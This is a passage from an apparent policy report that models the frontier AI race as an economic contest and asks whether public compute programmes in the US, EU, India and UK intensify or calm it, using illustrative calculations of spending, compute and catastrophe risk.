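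To see where the formula comes from, suppose one developer speeds up enough to finish a month early. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25%. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to 35.0%, which adds 2.5% to its expected gain, or κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols. The total benefit of the extra speed is therefore 2.75%.

The developer weighs this against the added danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Each of the three developers causes a third of the industry's hazard, so one that speeds up alone adds a third of what all three would add together. A developer will therefore accept a month of delay only if a third of the reduction from all three delaying is worth at least 2.75%. The joint reduction must then be at least 8.3%, or 0.083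 of cumulative hazard. This is why the formula multiplies the private benefit by N.

A common rule that sets the same pace for every developer has a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%. Nobody gains or loses a head start when all of them slow down together, and the rule takes account of the whole reduction in danger. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points that a racing developer demands, so a change in κ has a large effect:

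| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute going to capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers (baseline) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, contest half as decisive | 4.5 (calculated from the formula) | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
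| Three developers, speed wins no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The pace and the danger are the same with five developers as with four, because research already uses all the compute that safety work doesn't.

Public compute would thus slow this race if it made the contest less decisive, and speed it up if it brought a fourth developer to the frontier. Gan assumes that a newcomer brings its own compute and that the industry's hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. When he instead holds the hazard of each developer's project constant, each developer may do less research as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five developers. All his developers are identical, so the model does not cover a laggard catching up.

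If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. These results support the view that restraint has to be mutual.

These numbers come from an illustrative calibration in a working paper. Gan treats a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as the upper end of a range and repeats the exercise with a 25% chance. The hurdle for racing developers then falls to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule would lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

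The contest matters less in this safer case. Removing it closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline. Even these shares overstate the contest's importance, because they depend on removing it first. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest afterwards closes only 20% of the gap in the safer case and 39% in the baseline. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 44% of the gap in the safer case and 65% in the baseline. So anyone who thinks AI is less dangerous should expect a less decisive contest to remove a smaller share of the excess risk.

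### Sharing findings and sharing compute

In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately would bring developers fully to the pace of the common rule. Ending the contest for a head start explains only part of this effect, because that alone would leave a 12% chance of catastrophe.

Publication also changes how a developer weighs the danger. With separate frontiers, a developer that slows down bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only a third of the hazard. With a shared frontier, where every developer builds on the same findings, slowing down delays everyone's arrival by only a third as much and still removes a third of the hazard. The developer therefore makes the same trade-off between delay and danger as the industry as a whole, which lowers the hurdle to r and the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

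Shared compute does neither of these things if its users keep their findings private. A government could require users to publish as a condition of access, but Gan notes that research kept outside the shared frontier gives developers a private reason to speed up again. A delay before publication restores part of the head start. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

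Leading developers are unlikely to publish everything voluntarily. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. A team that publishes its model progresses faster thanks to outside contributors and a better reputation, but its rivals learn from the model too, so it publishes only if it gains more than its best rival does. A team far behind can easily meet this condition because it has little to teach the leaders. If public compute helped that team catch up, its work would be more useful to rivals and it would have less reason to publish. Equal access could therefore reduce voluntary openness unless the terms of access required publication.

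## The case that public compute leaves the frontier race alone

Most current public compute programmes serve university researchers, students and small companies, who do not compete with the frontier developers. The programmes are also tiny compared with what the largest companies spend. The arguments that public compute would speed up or calm the race both assume that it reaches serious contenders. If it doesn't, it changes neither the cost ratio between contenders nor the value of their private spending, so the race continues as before.

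### What governments offer, and to whom

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has been a pilot since January 2024. According to MeriTalk, it has supported more than 800 research projects, and more than 25 companies have taken part. On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the pilot, announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a single portal for users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. Researchers apply with a project and receive a fixed amount of computing time. NAIRR still has no permanent status. When FedScoop covered the CREATE AI Act's return to the Senate in spring 2026, a companion bill had already been in the House for almost a year.

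In August 2026 the NSF announced another $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together in these hubs to give researchers, students and educators more compute.

The sums pledged to the Genesis Mission are nominally larger. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts the companies' pledges at $2.4 billion. Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, so two chipmakers account for more than 60% of the total. The companies promised credits and tools rather than cash, and the White House did not explain how it calculated the dollar values or over what period the companies would deliver. If the credits are valued at list price, they may cost the companies much less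 to provide.

National Compute's planned gift may be part of this total. The company is not on the White House list, but Amp, which shares a founder with National Compute, is listed at the same $100 million. Apart from the gift, National Compute's customers pay for what they use. Antena 3 reports that each public-sector user will get $100 in free credits.

The European Union has gone furthest towards public compute on an industrial scale. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, oversees 19 "AI factories". These are computing centres with specialist staff that offer free support to startups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that some are running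 and others are still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has computing capacity equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The EU also wants up to seven "gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires capacity equal to at least 75,000 H100s at smaller sites and 100,000 at larger ones. Private consortia would build and run the sites, and governments would buy a guaranteed share of the computing time. Some users would get a free allotment from that share, and others would buy time commercially. Researchers, public authorities and companies of all sizes could use the sites, and training frontier models is one of the stated purposes.

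No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU first set the bid deadline for 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so governments could complete their budgets. The deadline for the larger sites has since moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

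Part of the problem is that most of the planned money is not yet secured. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, puts public support for AI gigafactories at up to €10 billion, which the EU hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and that the rest of its share depends on a budget that member states have not agreed on. Eighteen governments have promised about €3 billion between them, according to Politico reporting cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government declined because it had no room in its budget.

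The EU's €1 billion covers only a first phase, in which the four smaller sites must each match the capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer and the three larger ones may reach twice that. The tender figures imply a total of at most about 240,000 H100-equivalents across the seven sites in this phase, compared with at least 600,000 if the sites are all completed.

India is the main example of discounted compute. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion. About 44% of this is for compute, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Private providers had made more than 45,000 processors available by June 2026. Startups and researchers pay about Rs 65 an hour for one, well under a dollar, according to Sahdev's *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

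Indian developers can buy only a limited amount of compute at this price, however. The government approves processor hours project by project, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 9.3 million hours for 237 projects. That is an average of about 39,000 hours per project, or 54 processors running for a month (illustrative calculation). A developer that needs more has to pay the market price. The price that matters in the contest model is that of the last unit a rival buys, so India's discount works like an allotment for any developer that reaches the limit.

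The approved hours would keep only about 1,060 of the 45,000 processors on offer busy for a year. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the providers may sell capacity to foreign customers instead. If subsidised supply exceeds domestic demand, something besides a shortage of compute was holding domestic users back.

The United Kingdom and California have smaller schemes. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies free computing time, mainly on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia processors, and Dawn in Cambridge. The British government promised in its July 2025 Compute Roadmap to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. California's CalCompute is still a plan. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report to the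 legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the work is funded.

| Programme | Capacity or budget | Main users | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | More than 800 projects since 2024 | Researchers, educators, students | Allotment |
| NSF regional hubs (US) | $100 million | Researchers, students, educators | Shared regional resources |
| Genesis Mission credits (US) | $2.4 billion pledged by companies | Scientists working on federal research challenges | Allotment |
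| AI factories (EU) | 19 sites, the largest equal to about 24,000 H100s | Researchers, companies, public bodies | Mostly allotments |
| Gigafactories (EU) | Up to seven planned, each equal to at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100s | Researchers, companies, public bodies | Public purchase of time, with the rest sold |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Two main machines, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | Researchers, small companies | Allotment |
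| IndiaAI Mission | More than 45,000 processors | Startups, researchers | Discount on a limited number of hours |
| CalCompute (California) | No machines yet | To be decided | To be decided |

### How small the programmes are

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) totals the four companies' planned investment for the year. The NSF's hubs programme is about 0.014% of that sum, and all the Genesis Mission credits together are about 0.33% (calculated). These percentages give only an order of magnitude, because the companies' figure includes data centres for ordinary cloud services and for running finished models, and the hubs will spend their money over several years. Even so, if only a tenth of the companies' investment went into the frontier race, the whole hubs programme would equal about half a day of that spending.

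Public and private sites can also be compared by electricity use. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 946 megawatts. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. If Europe built all seven gigafactories at their minimum size with H100s, together they would draw about 840 megawatts, less than Colossus 2 alone (illustrative calculation). Newer chips would lower that figure, but Colossus 2 also gets more computing per megawatt because it uses newer chips.

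EKA-1, a model trained under the Indian programme and released by the company Socket AI in 2026, gives an idea of what such sums can buy. It has 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so EKA-1 needed at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at a realistic pace could do that in about eight hours (illustrative calculation). Socket AI built EKA-1 for mathematics, coding and reasoning in more than 100 languages, and it can run on machines with no internet connection. An Indian ministry that wants such a system isn't choosing between EKA-1 and the most capable model in the world, so Socket AI is largely pursuing a different prize from frontier developers.

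Sahdev also argues that subsidised processors would achieve little because computing gets cheaper every year without government help. A subsidy mostly gives users, a few years early, what they could have afforded later anyway. This is plausible for a fixed level of capability but less convincing for the race, where the level needed to compete keeps rising and chip rents are also rising during the present shortage.

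### The price at which a newcomer enters

A government could still hope that a large enough discount on compute would turn a university spin-off or a national champion into a frontier developer. In the contest model, a newcomer buys no compute until the price it is offered falls below a certain level.

If three frontier developers each pay 1 for a unit of compute and r = 1, they buy 2/3 of a unit in total, by the formula for several rivals given earlier. Suppose a newcomer then buys a very small amount x at a price of c per unit. Its chance of winning is about x divided by 2/3, or 1.5x, and it pays c·x. The newcomer therefore stays out unless c is below 1.5.

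| Newcomer's price | Newcomer buys | Each leader buys | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In an illustrative case, a subsidy cuts a newcomer's price for usable compute from 100 to 20, but nobody's purchases change. The leaders do not respond because they face no new rival. Nobody has measured the actual price for a typical newcomer.

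The threshold falls as the number of leaders rises. With n equal leaders, a newcomer takes part only if its price is below n/(n − 1) times theirs, which is twice their price for two leaders and about 1.33 times for four. With a single leader there is no threshold, so a laggard paying four times the leader's price still took part in the two-rival examples. A discount should therefore matter more if the race is between the United States and China than if it is among several well-funded companies.

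Even a newcomer below the threshold may stay out. At a price of 1.2, it could expect to gain only about 2% of the prize after paying for its compute, so it would lose money by entering if it first had to spend more than that on a team, data and a cluster of the minimum useful size. At a price of 1, the limit is about 6%.

When the contest is less decisive, with r below 1, the sharp threshold disappears. A small first purchase is always worth more than it costs, so every possible rival buys something. With r = 1/2, the same 80% discount raises the newcomer's chance of winning from about 0.5% to 2.4%, and each leader reduces its own purchase by about 1%. The result for the leaders is therefore nearly the same as when the newcomer stays out.

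In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treat the race as an all-pay auction and find that only the most competitive teams take part. They expect the number of such teams to stay small because AGI is hard to build. They also find that adding a second prize, for a system that falls short of AGI, makes it more likely that somebody will reach AGI, since teams have more to gain from trying.

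They advise governments to tax AI and use public procurement, partly because this would raise the amount of research needed to compete. Public compute for newcomers would instead make that requirement easier to meet. But if only the strongest few teams ever take part, helping a team far below them would not change who competes. It could matter only for the few teams just below the threshold.

A free allotment of compute avoids the threshold, since even a team with very high costs will use it, but it has little effect unless it is large. In an illustrative calculation, a newcomer facing the three leaders receives 0.01 units free, equal to 1.5% of the leaders' combined compute, and buys nothing more. It wins with a probability of about 1.5%, and each leader cuts its purchase by less than 1%. At 1.5% of the $725 billion of planned investment, the allotment would be worth about $11 billion in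 one year for one recipient, roughly what the EU and its member states hope to spend on all seven gigafactories over several years.

Governments, however, may not judge entry by profit. If a government values winning twice as much as the companies do, it will accept a price twice as high, so the threshold against three leaders rises from 1.5 to 3. The EU's stated aim for its gigafactories is "sovereignty", meaning control over key technologies, and it might pay for a European frontier developer that no investor would fund. This is the most direct way public compute could add a contender, but so far the plans don't do that. A gigafactory has to serve many users at once, and industry experts quoted in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* describe a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them. At a large site of the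 minimum size, a developer that got all the training capacity would have the equivalent of 50,000 H100s.

The experts also doubt that anyone would use it that way, because few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training models and 70% is for using them. Their criticism is second-hand and the report does not name them, but it is consistent with the weak demand for processors in India.

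### How public research could reach the frontier anyway

Universities can affect frontier developers without competing with them. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published FlashAttention, a way of ordering a central calculation in language models so that chips spend less time moving data. Developers across the industry adopted it, which made their chips more productive. The research itself required little compute by frontier standards.

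Public compute that leads to more discoveries of this kind could speed up the race without adding a contender. In an illustrative calculation with three developers, a published method that makes each unit of compute 10% more effective for everyone leaves their spending unchanged and gives each of them 10% more effective compute. Adding a fourth developer on equal terms raises total compute by about 12%, but each of the original three then buys less. A shared discovery could therefore matter more than a new rival for how fast the leaders move.

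Spillovers are the best objection to the claim that small programmes cannot matter, because the benefit of an idea does not depend on how much its discovery cost. But public compute may add few such ideas, since researchers would have found some of them on other machines and frontier developers employ large teams to look for the same improvements. Spillovers can also reduce danger, because better tests of AI systems would help every developer. The CREATE AI Act, as FedScoop describes it, would provide places to test AI systems in cooperation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards.

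Public programmes also train people. NAIRR has supported thousands of innovators and students, some of whom will probably go on to work for frontier developers. Trade groups that represent large technology companies, including the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, back the CREATE AI Act. Their support, like the Genesis Mission pledges, suggests that incumbents do not fear new rivals from such programmes, although companies may also support a popular bill because they lose nothing by doing so.

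### Whether the programmes will stay small

National Compute aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030, about twice the present power of Colossus 2. The gigafactories, if Europe finishes them, would have 25 times JUPITER's capacity. Anyone who judges public compute only by what existed in 2026 could therefore underestimate its effect.

But private compute is growing as well. Britain has promised a twentyfold expansion in five years, or about 82% a year, while the four companies planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than in 2025. If private investment kept growing at that rate, the British resource would grow only slightly faster than private spending. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so private compute would grow faster than spending, and the British resource would probably fall further behind. Private growth may slow, and a government with a fixed plan could then catch up somewhat. National Compute's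 capacity will mostly go to paying customers, who may include companies already in the race.

How an operator divides capacity also matters more than how much the total grows. If a cluster the size of Colossus 2 were split equally among a thousand research groups, each would get less than one megawatt. To create a new contender, a government would have to favour a few projects, which conflicts with the usual argument that such programmes widen access.

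### Public money and the incumbents

The warning that cloud subsidies can strengthen the largest providers goes back at least to 2021, when the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, responded to the US government's plans for NAIRR. They argued that a national resource built on commercial cloud services would also make researchers more dependent on those providers, so wider access to infrastructure would not necessarily bring wider control over it.

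If researchers spend a grant on Google's or Amazon's cloud, the provider can invest the revenue in its own models. At the present scale this is negligible, because the whole hubs budget would pay for about an hour and a quarter of the four companies' planned investment in 2026. Dependence on the providers could last longer, since students who learn on one company's tools may keep using them, and academics who rely on donated credits may be slower to criticise the donor. This concern also applies to the Genesis Mission, because most of its credits come from companies that sell chips, models or cloud services, even though these companies are giving money rather than receiving it.

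To avoid dependence on foreign operators, the EU requires the lead organisation in each gigafactory consortium to be under European control and data to stay within the EU. Spain's bid brings together two governments, a bank, a builder, a telephone company and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company. But the public funds cover only the AI chips, according to Fakti.bg, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Much of the public money would therefore go to American chipmakers. Nvidia sells to most frontier developers, so the spending would help Nvidia more than any one of them and have little effect on the cost ratio between rivals.

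### Oversight of the users

A programme too small to change the frontier race can still help someone build a dangerous system, especially as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to govern AI through compute: letting regulators see who is developing large models, directing resources towards chosen uses and enforcing rules. A public operator can do all three, because it approves users, sees how much compute they use and can withdraw access.

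The terms of access limit how closely a public compute operator can monitor its users. The gigafactory tender promises companies exclusive control of their data and proprietary models, which it describes as necessary to attract them. An operator that keeps this promise could still notice an unusually large training run but could not freely inspect the resulting model.

National Compute has started a testing programme alongside its network. In "Grid Defense", government agencies set their own tests for AI models, an AI agent coordinates the work, and researchers receive anonymised results. Developers then decide for themselves whether to release their models. If the leading developers agreed to take part, such a programme could give governments useful information about frontier systems even if the compute itself did not affect the race.

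## How more equality and less decisiveness add up

Public compute that reaches serious contenders could bring them closer together and also make their private spending count for less. Levelling raises spending, and a fall in decisiveness usually lowers it. Häfner and Nöldeke's formula can show the net effect, because it includes both the decisiveness r and the cost ratio k:

money each rival spends = r·kʳ / (1 + kʳ)²

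By this formula, each rival spends r times the product of the leader's and the laggard's chances of winning. That product is largest, at 0.25, when both chances are 50%, and it is 0.16 when they are 80% and 20%. Levelling raises this product and therefore raises spending.

The formula holds for r up to 1 + 1/kʳ. This limit falls to about 1.08 at k = 10 but never below 1, so the formula always holds for a race with r = 1. The numerical results that follow are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

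### How far decisiveness must fall

Suppose the race starts at r = 1 and public compute then equalizes the rivals' prices, so k falls to 1. Each rival now spends r/4 instead of k/(1 + k)². If r stays at 1, spending rises. It returns to its old level only if r falls to

break-even r for private spending = 4k / (1 + k)²

Total compute was 1/(1 + k) before levelling and is r/2 afterwards, so it returns to its old level at

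break-even r for compute = 2 / (1 + k)

The second value is lower because the discount lets the laggard buy more compute with the same money.

| Cost ratio before levelling | Leader's chance of winning | Total private spending | Total compute | r that cancels the rise in spending | r that cancels the rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
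| 4 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

If the rivals are nearly equal to begin with, levelling adds very little spending, and a 1% or 2% fall in decisiveness is enough to calm the race by that measure. If they are far apart, levelling adds much more. At k = 10, full levelling triples private spending, and decisiveness has to fall by two thirds to cancel the increase.

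The break-even values depend on the gap between the two rivals' chances of winning before levelling. For total compute to stay the same, decisiveness must fall by a proportion equal to that gap. For private spending to stay the same, it must fall by the square of the gap. If the leader's chance is 80% and the laggard's is 20%, the gap is 0.6, so decisiveness must fall by 60% to keep total compute the same and by 36% to keep private spending the same. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the figures are 10% and 1%. Nobody has measured k for the AI race, but people who follow it often have a view on who is likely to win, and that view is enough to apply the rule if we assume that r starts at 1.

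These falls in r are large. A rival with twice the compute wins 67% of the time at r = 1, 61% at r = 0.64 and 53% at r = 0.18. When rivals are very unequal, cancelling the effect of levelling on compute would therefore require a race in which doubling one's compute barely changes the chance of winning.

The r needed to cancel the effect of levelling depends on how calm is measured. The leader pays 1 per unit of compute throughout, so its compute returns to its old level at the same r as private spending. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, also considers the winner's expected effort, which here is the compute behind whichever system wins. At k = 4, full levelling raises this from 0.136 to 0.25 units, and r would have to fall to 0.54 to cancel the rise. If the government's subsidy counts as race spending, and the laggard's extra cost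 is real, r would have to fall to 0.26 to bring total spending back to its old level.

Partial levelling needs almost as large a fall in decisiveness as full levelling to offset the rise in private spending. If public compute cuts the cost ratio from 4 to 2, spending returns to its old level when decisiveness (r) falls to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for equal prices. Most of the discouragement effect is gone once the laggard pays only twice as much as the leader.

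### Other starting points

Levelling matters less in Jensen and colleagues' example, where decisiveness (r) is one half. At k = 4, the leader's chance of winning is only 67%. The gap between the two sides' chances is a third, so decisiveness needs to fall by only a ninth, to 0.44, for private spending to stay the same after full levelling.

A winner-take-all race is much harder to calm. In an all-pay auction, two unequal rivals together spend 1/k of the prize on average, while equal rivals spend r/2 of it when decisiveness, r, is below 2. To cancel the rise in spending from levelling, decisiveness would have to fall from a very high level to 2/k, or 0.5 at k = 4. If even a small lead in compute settles the race, levelling should therefore intensify it unless public compute also makes such a lead matter far less.

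The effect also depends on how a government levels costs. The cases so far make compute cheaper for the laggard. If a government instead charged the leader more and used the money to help the laggard, both might pay 2.5 per unit instead of 1 and 4. At r = 1, total compute would stay at 0.20 units and the leader's compute would fall from 0.16 units to 0.10, but the rivals' total private spending would rise from 0.32 to 0.50. The extra compute in the table therefore comes from the lower price rather than from equality itself. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue more broadly that the discouragement effect has no firm theoretical basis in single-round contests, partly because in some models the result depends on how one defines inequality.

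### When less decisiveness raises spending

If public compute makes the race less decisive but leaves the rivals unequal, private spending can rise. Suppose k = 10 and r = 1, so the leader wins with probability 91% and the two rivals together spend 0.165 of the prize. If r drops to 0.67 with k still at 10, the leader's chance falls to 82% and total spending rises to 0.194, an increase of 18%. The laggard spends more because it has a better chance of winning, and the leader spends more to protect its position. Spending returns to its original level only when r has fallen to about 0.41.

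Nti's *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (2004) examines which contest design gets the most total effort from unequal rivals. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (2010), studies rivals whose costs differ, as they do here, and treats r as the accuracy with which an organiser picks the winner. If one rival's cost is six times the other's, both try hardest at r = 0.86. Greater accuracy discourages the weaker rival, and less accuracy gives both less reason to try.

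In Wang's formula, the turning point comes when the leader's odds of winning are about 4.68 to 1, a probability of 82%. If the leader's odds are higher than that, a small fall in decisiveness makes both rivals spend more. At r = 1, this happens whenever k is above 4.68. The more unequal the rivals are, the further decisiveness has to fall before spending starts to drop.

Wang gives the example of the International Table Tennis Federation, which made upsets more likely by shortening games from 21 points to 11. China was so dominant that other teams had little reason to try, and Wang suggests that one purpose of the change was to encourage them to try harder, which would in turn encourage the Chinese team. A government that wants a calmer AI race could accidentally increase the competitors' effort in the same way.

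The next table shows total private spending for different combinations of k and r. Moving up a column represents levelling, and moving right represents a less decisive race.

| Cost ratio | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

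A policy that cut the cost ratio k from 4 to 2 and decisiveness r from 1 to 0.6 would lower private spending slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29. A policy that cut k from 10 to 4, with the same fall in r, would raise spending from 0.17 to 0.25. At r = 0.2, the cost ratio has little effect on spending, because neither rival can gain much by spending.

In very decisive races, a moderate fall in r can raise effort even if the rivals are not far apart. Sahm combines several authors' results to trace total effort across all values of r. For unequal rivals, total effort is zero at r = 0, rises to a single peak, then falls until r = 2 and stays at the all-pay auction level for higher r. At k = 2, for example, total compute averages 0.375 units in the all-pay auction but reaches about 0.42 at r = 1.38. It drops below 0.375 only when r is less than 1.18. At k = 4, r has to fall below 0.59 before the race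 uses less compute than the all-pay auction.

This warning depends on the Tullock formula. Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules*, compare it with a formula in which part of the outcome is pure chance. With probability λ, the rivals' shares of total effort determine their chances of winning, and otherwise each has the same chance:

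chance that rival i wins = λ·xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − λ)/2

Each rival then spends λ·k/(1 + k)², so more luck lowers spending however unequal the rivals are. At k = 10, cutting λ from 1 to 0.67 lowers total spending from 0.165 to 0.111, whereas cutting r to 0.67 raised it to 0.194. The break-even values in the first table are the same for λ as for r.

The two formulas differ in how much a small effort helps. A lower r makes a small amount of compute more effective, which gives the laggard a reason to buy more, whereas a lower λ helps the laggard even if it buys none. Jensen and colleagues assume diminishing returns to compute, which is a reason to use r. If the winner instead depends on something unrelated to compute, such as an unexpected discovery or a court ruling, λ describes the race better and the warning does not apply.

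### Why an allotment differs from a discount

A discount lowers k but gives no reason to expect r to fall. If public compute is a discount, the break-even values therefore show how much calming some other change would have to provide to offset it. Most existing programmes provide allotments, which work differently.

Suppose *r* = 1 and each rival receives *a* units of compute free and can buy more at its usual price. In Amegashie's formula, only the total compute that each rival uses affects its chance of winning, so free compute at first replaces purchases one for one. At *k* = 4, if each rival receives 0.02 free units, the leader still uses 0.16 units and the laggard 0.04, but each buys 0.02 fewer.

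This replacement continues until the allotment reaches 0.04 units, when the laggard no longer buys anything. A larger allotment gives the laggard more compute than it would have chosen to buy. The leader then buys until one more unit raises its chance of winning by exactly its price of 1:

a / (total compute)² = 1

Total compute is therefore √a, and the leader uses √a − a. The leader's use rises from 0.16 units to 0.25 as the allotment, a, grows from 0.04 to 0.25. Above an allotment of 0.25, neither rival buys any compute, and total compute is 2a.

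| Free units for each rival | Leader buys | Laggard buys | Leader uses | Total compute | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |

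An allotment of 0.04 units cuts the rivals' total private spending from 0.32 to 0.12 of the prize, mostly because the laggard no longer pays its high price. But together the rivals use as much compute as before, and their odds of winning stay the same. An allotment of 0.25 units ends private spending, but leaves each rival with as much compute as an equal-price discount would. Whether such a programme calms the race therefore depends on whether one measures private spending or compute.

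The effect of an allotment therefore depends on whether it exceeds the amount of compute that the weaker recipient would have bought anyway. A smaller allotment saves the rivals money, while a larger one levels the contest and makes the leader use more compute. The threshold is 1/(1 + k)² of the prize, or 0.11 units at k = 2 but only 0.008 at k = 10, so even a modest allotment can exceed it when the laggard is far behind.

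An allotment can also accompany a discount. If a discount lowers k from 4 to 1, an allotment of 0.09 units for each rival is enough to bring private spending back to 0.32. Total compute stays at 0.50 units because the rivals use the allotment in place of compute they would have bought. No allotment in this model reduces the total compute used in the race.

*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) compares the two kinds of help for an organiser who wants as much effort as possible. With r = 1, multiplying a contestant's effort, as a discount does, produces more effort than adding a head start, because contestants use a head start to replace their own effort. A government that wants less private spending can therefore choose the allotment, which acts as a head start.

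### Who receives the allotment

Some programmes would exclude the largest companies. If only the laggard receives free compute, the leader uses as much as it would if both received an equal allotment of up to 0.25 units each, but it pays for all of it. At k = 4, if the laggard alone receives 0.25 units, the leader buys 0.25, which is 56% more than it bought without the programme. Excluding the leader therefore saves public money and raises private spending, without slowing the leader down.

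Franke and colleagues find that an organiser gains from head starts only if one contestant is far ahead of the rest. With two rivals, k would have to be at least 3. Below that, the laggard cuts its own purchases by more than the leader adds.

Very decisive contests reverse much of this. In an all-pay auction, only the difference between the rivals' totals decides the winner. If both receive the same amount of free compute, that difference doesn't change and they buy as much as before, so the full allotment adds to the compute used in the race.

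A laggard-only allotment has an even stronger effect there, because the leader has to match the free compute before its own purchases count. At k = 4, giving the laggard 0.25 free units raises the leader's average purchase from 0.125 units to 0.375. The average then rises one-for-one with the allotment until the allotment reaches 0.75 units, when the leader buys 0.875 units on average, compared with 0.5 after an equal-price discount. Franke and colleagues likewise find that in all-pay auctions head starts raise effort more than multiplying a contestant's effort does, the opposite of their result for r = 1. The case for allotments as a calming measure therefore holds only if luck, talent or data also matter a good deal in the race.

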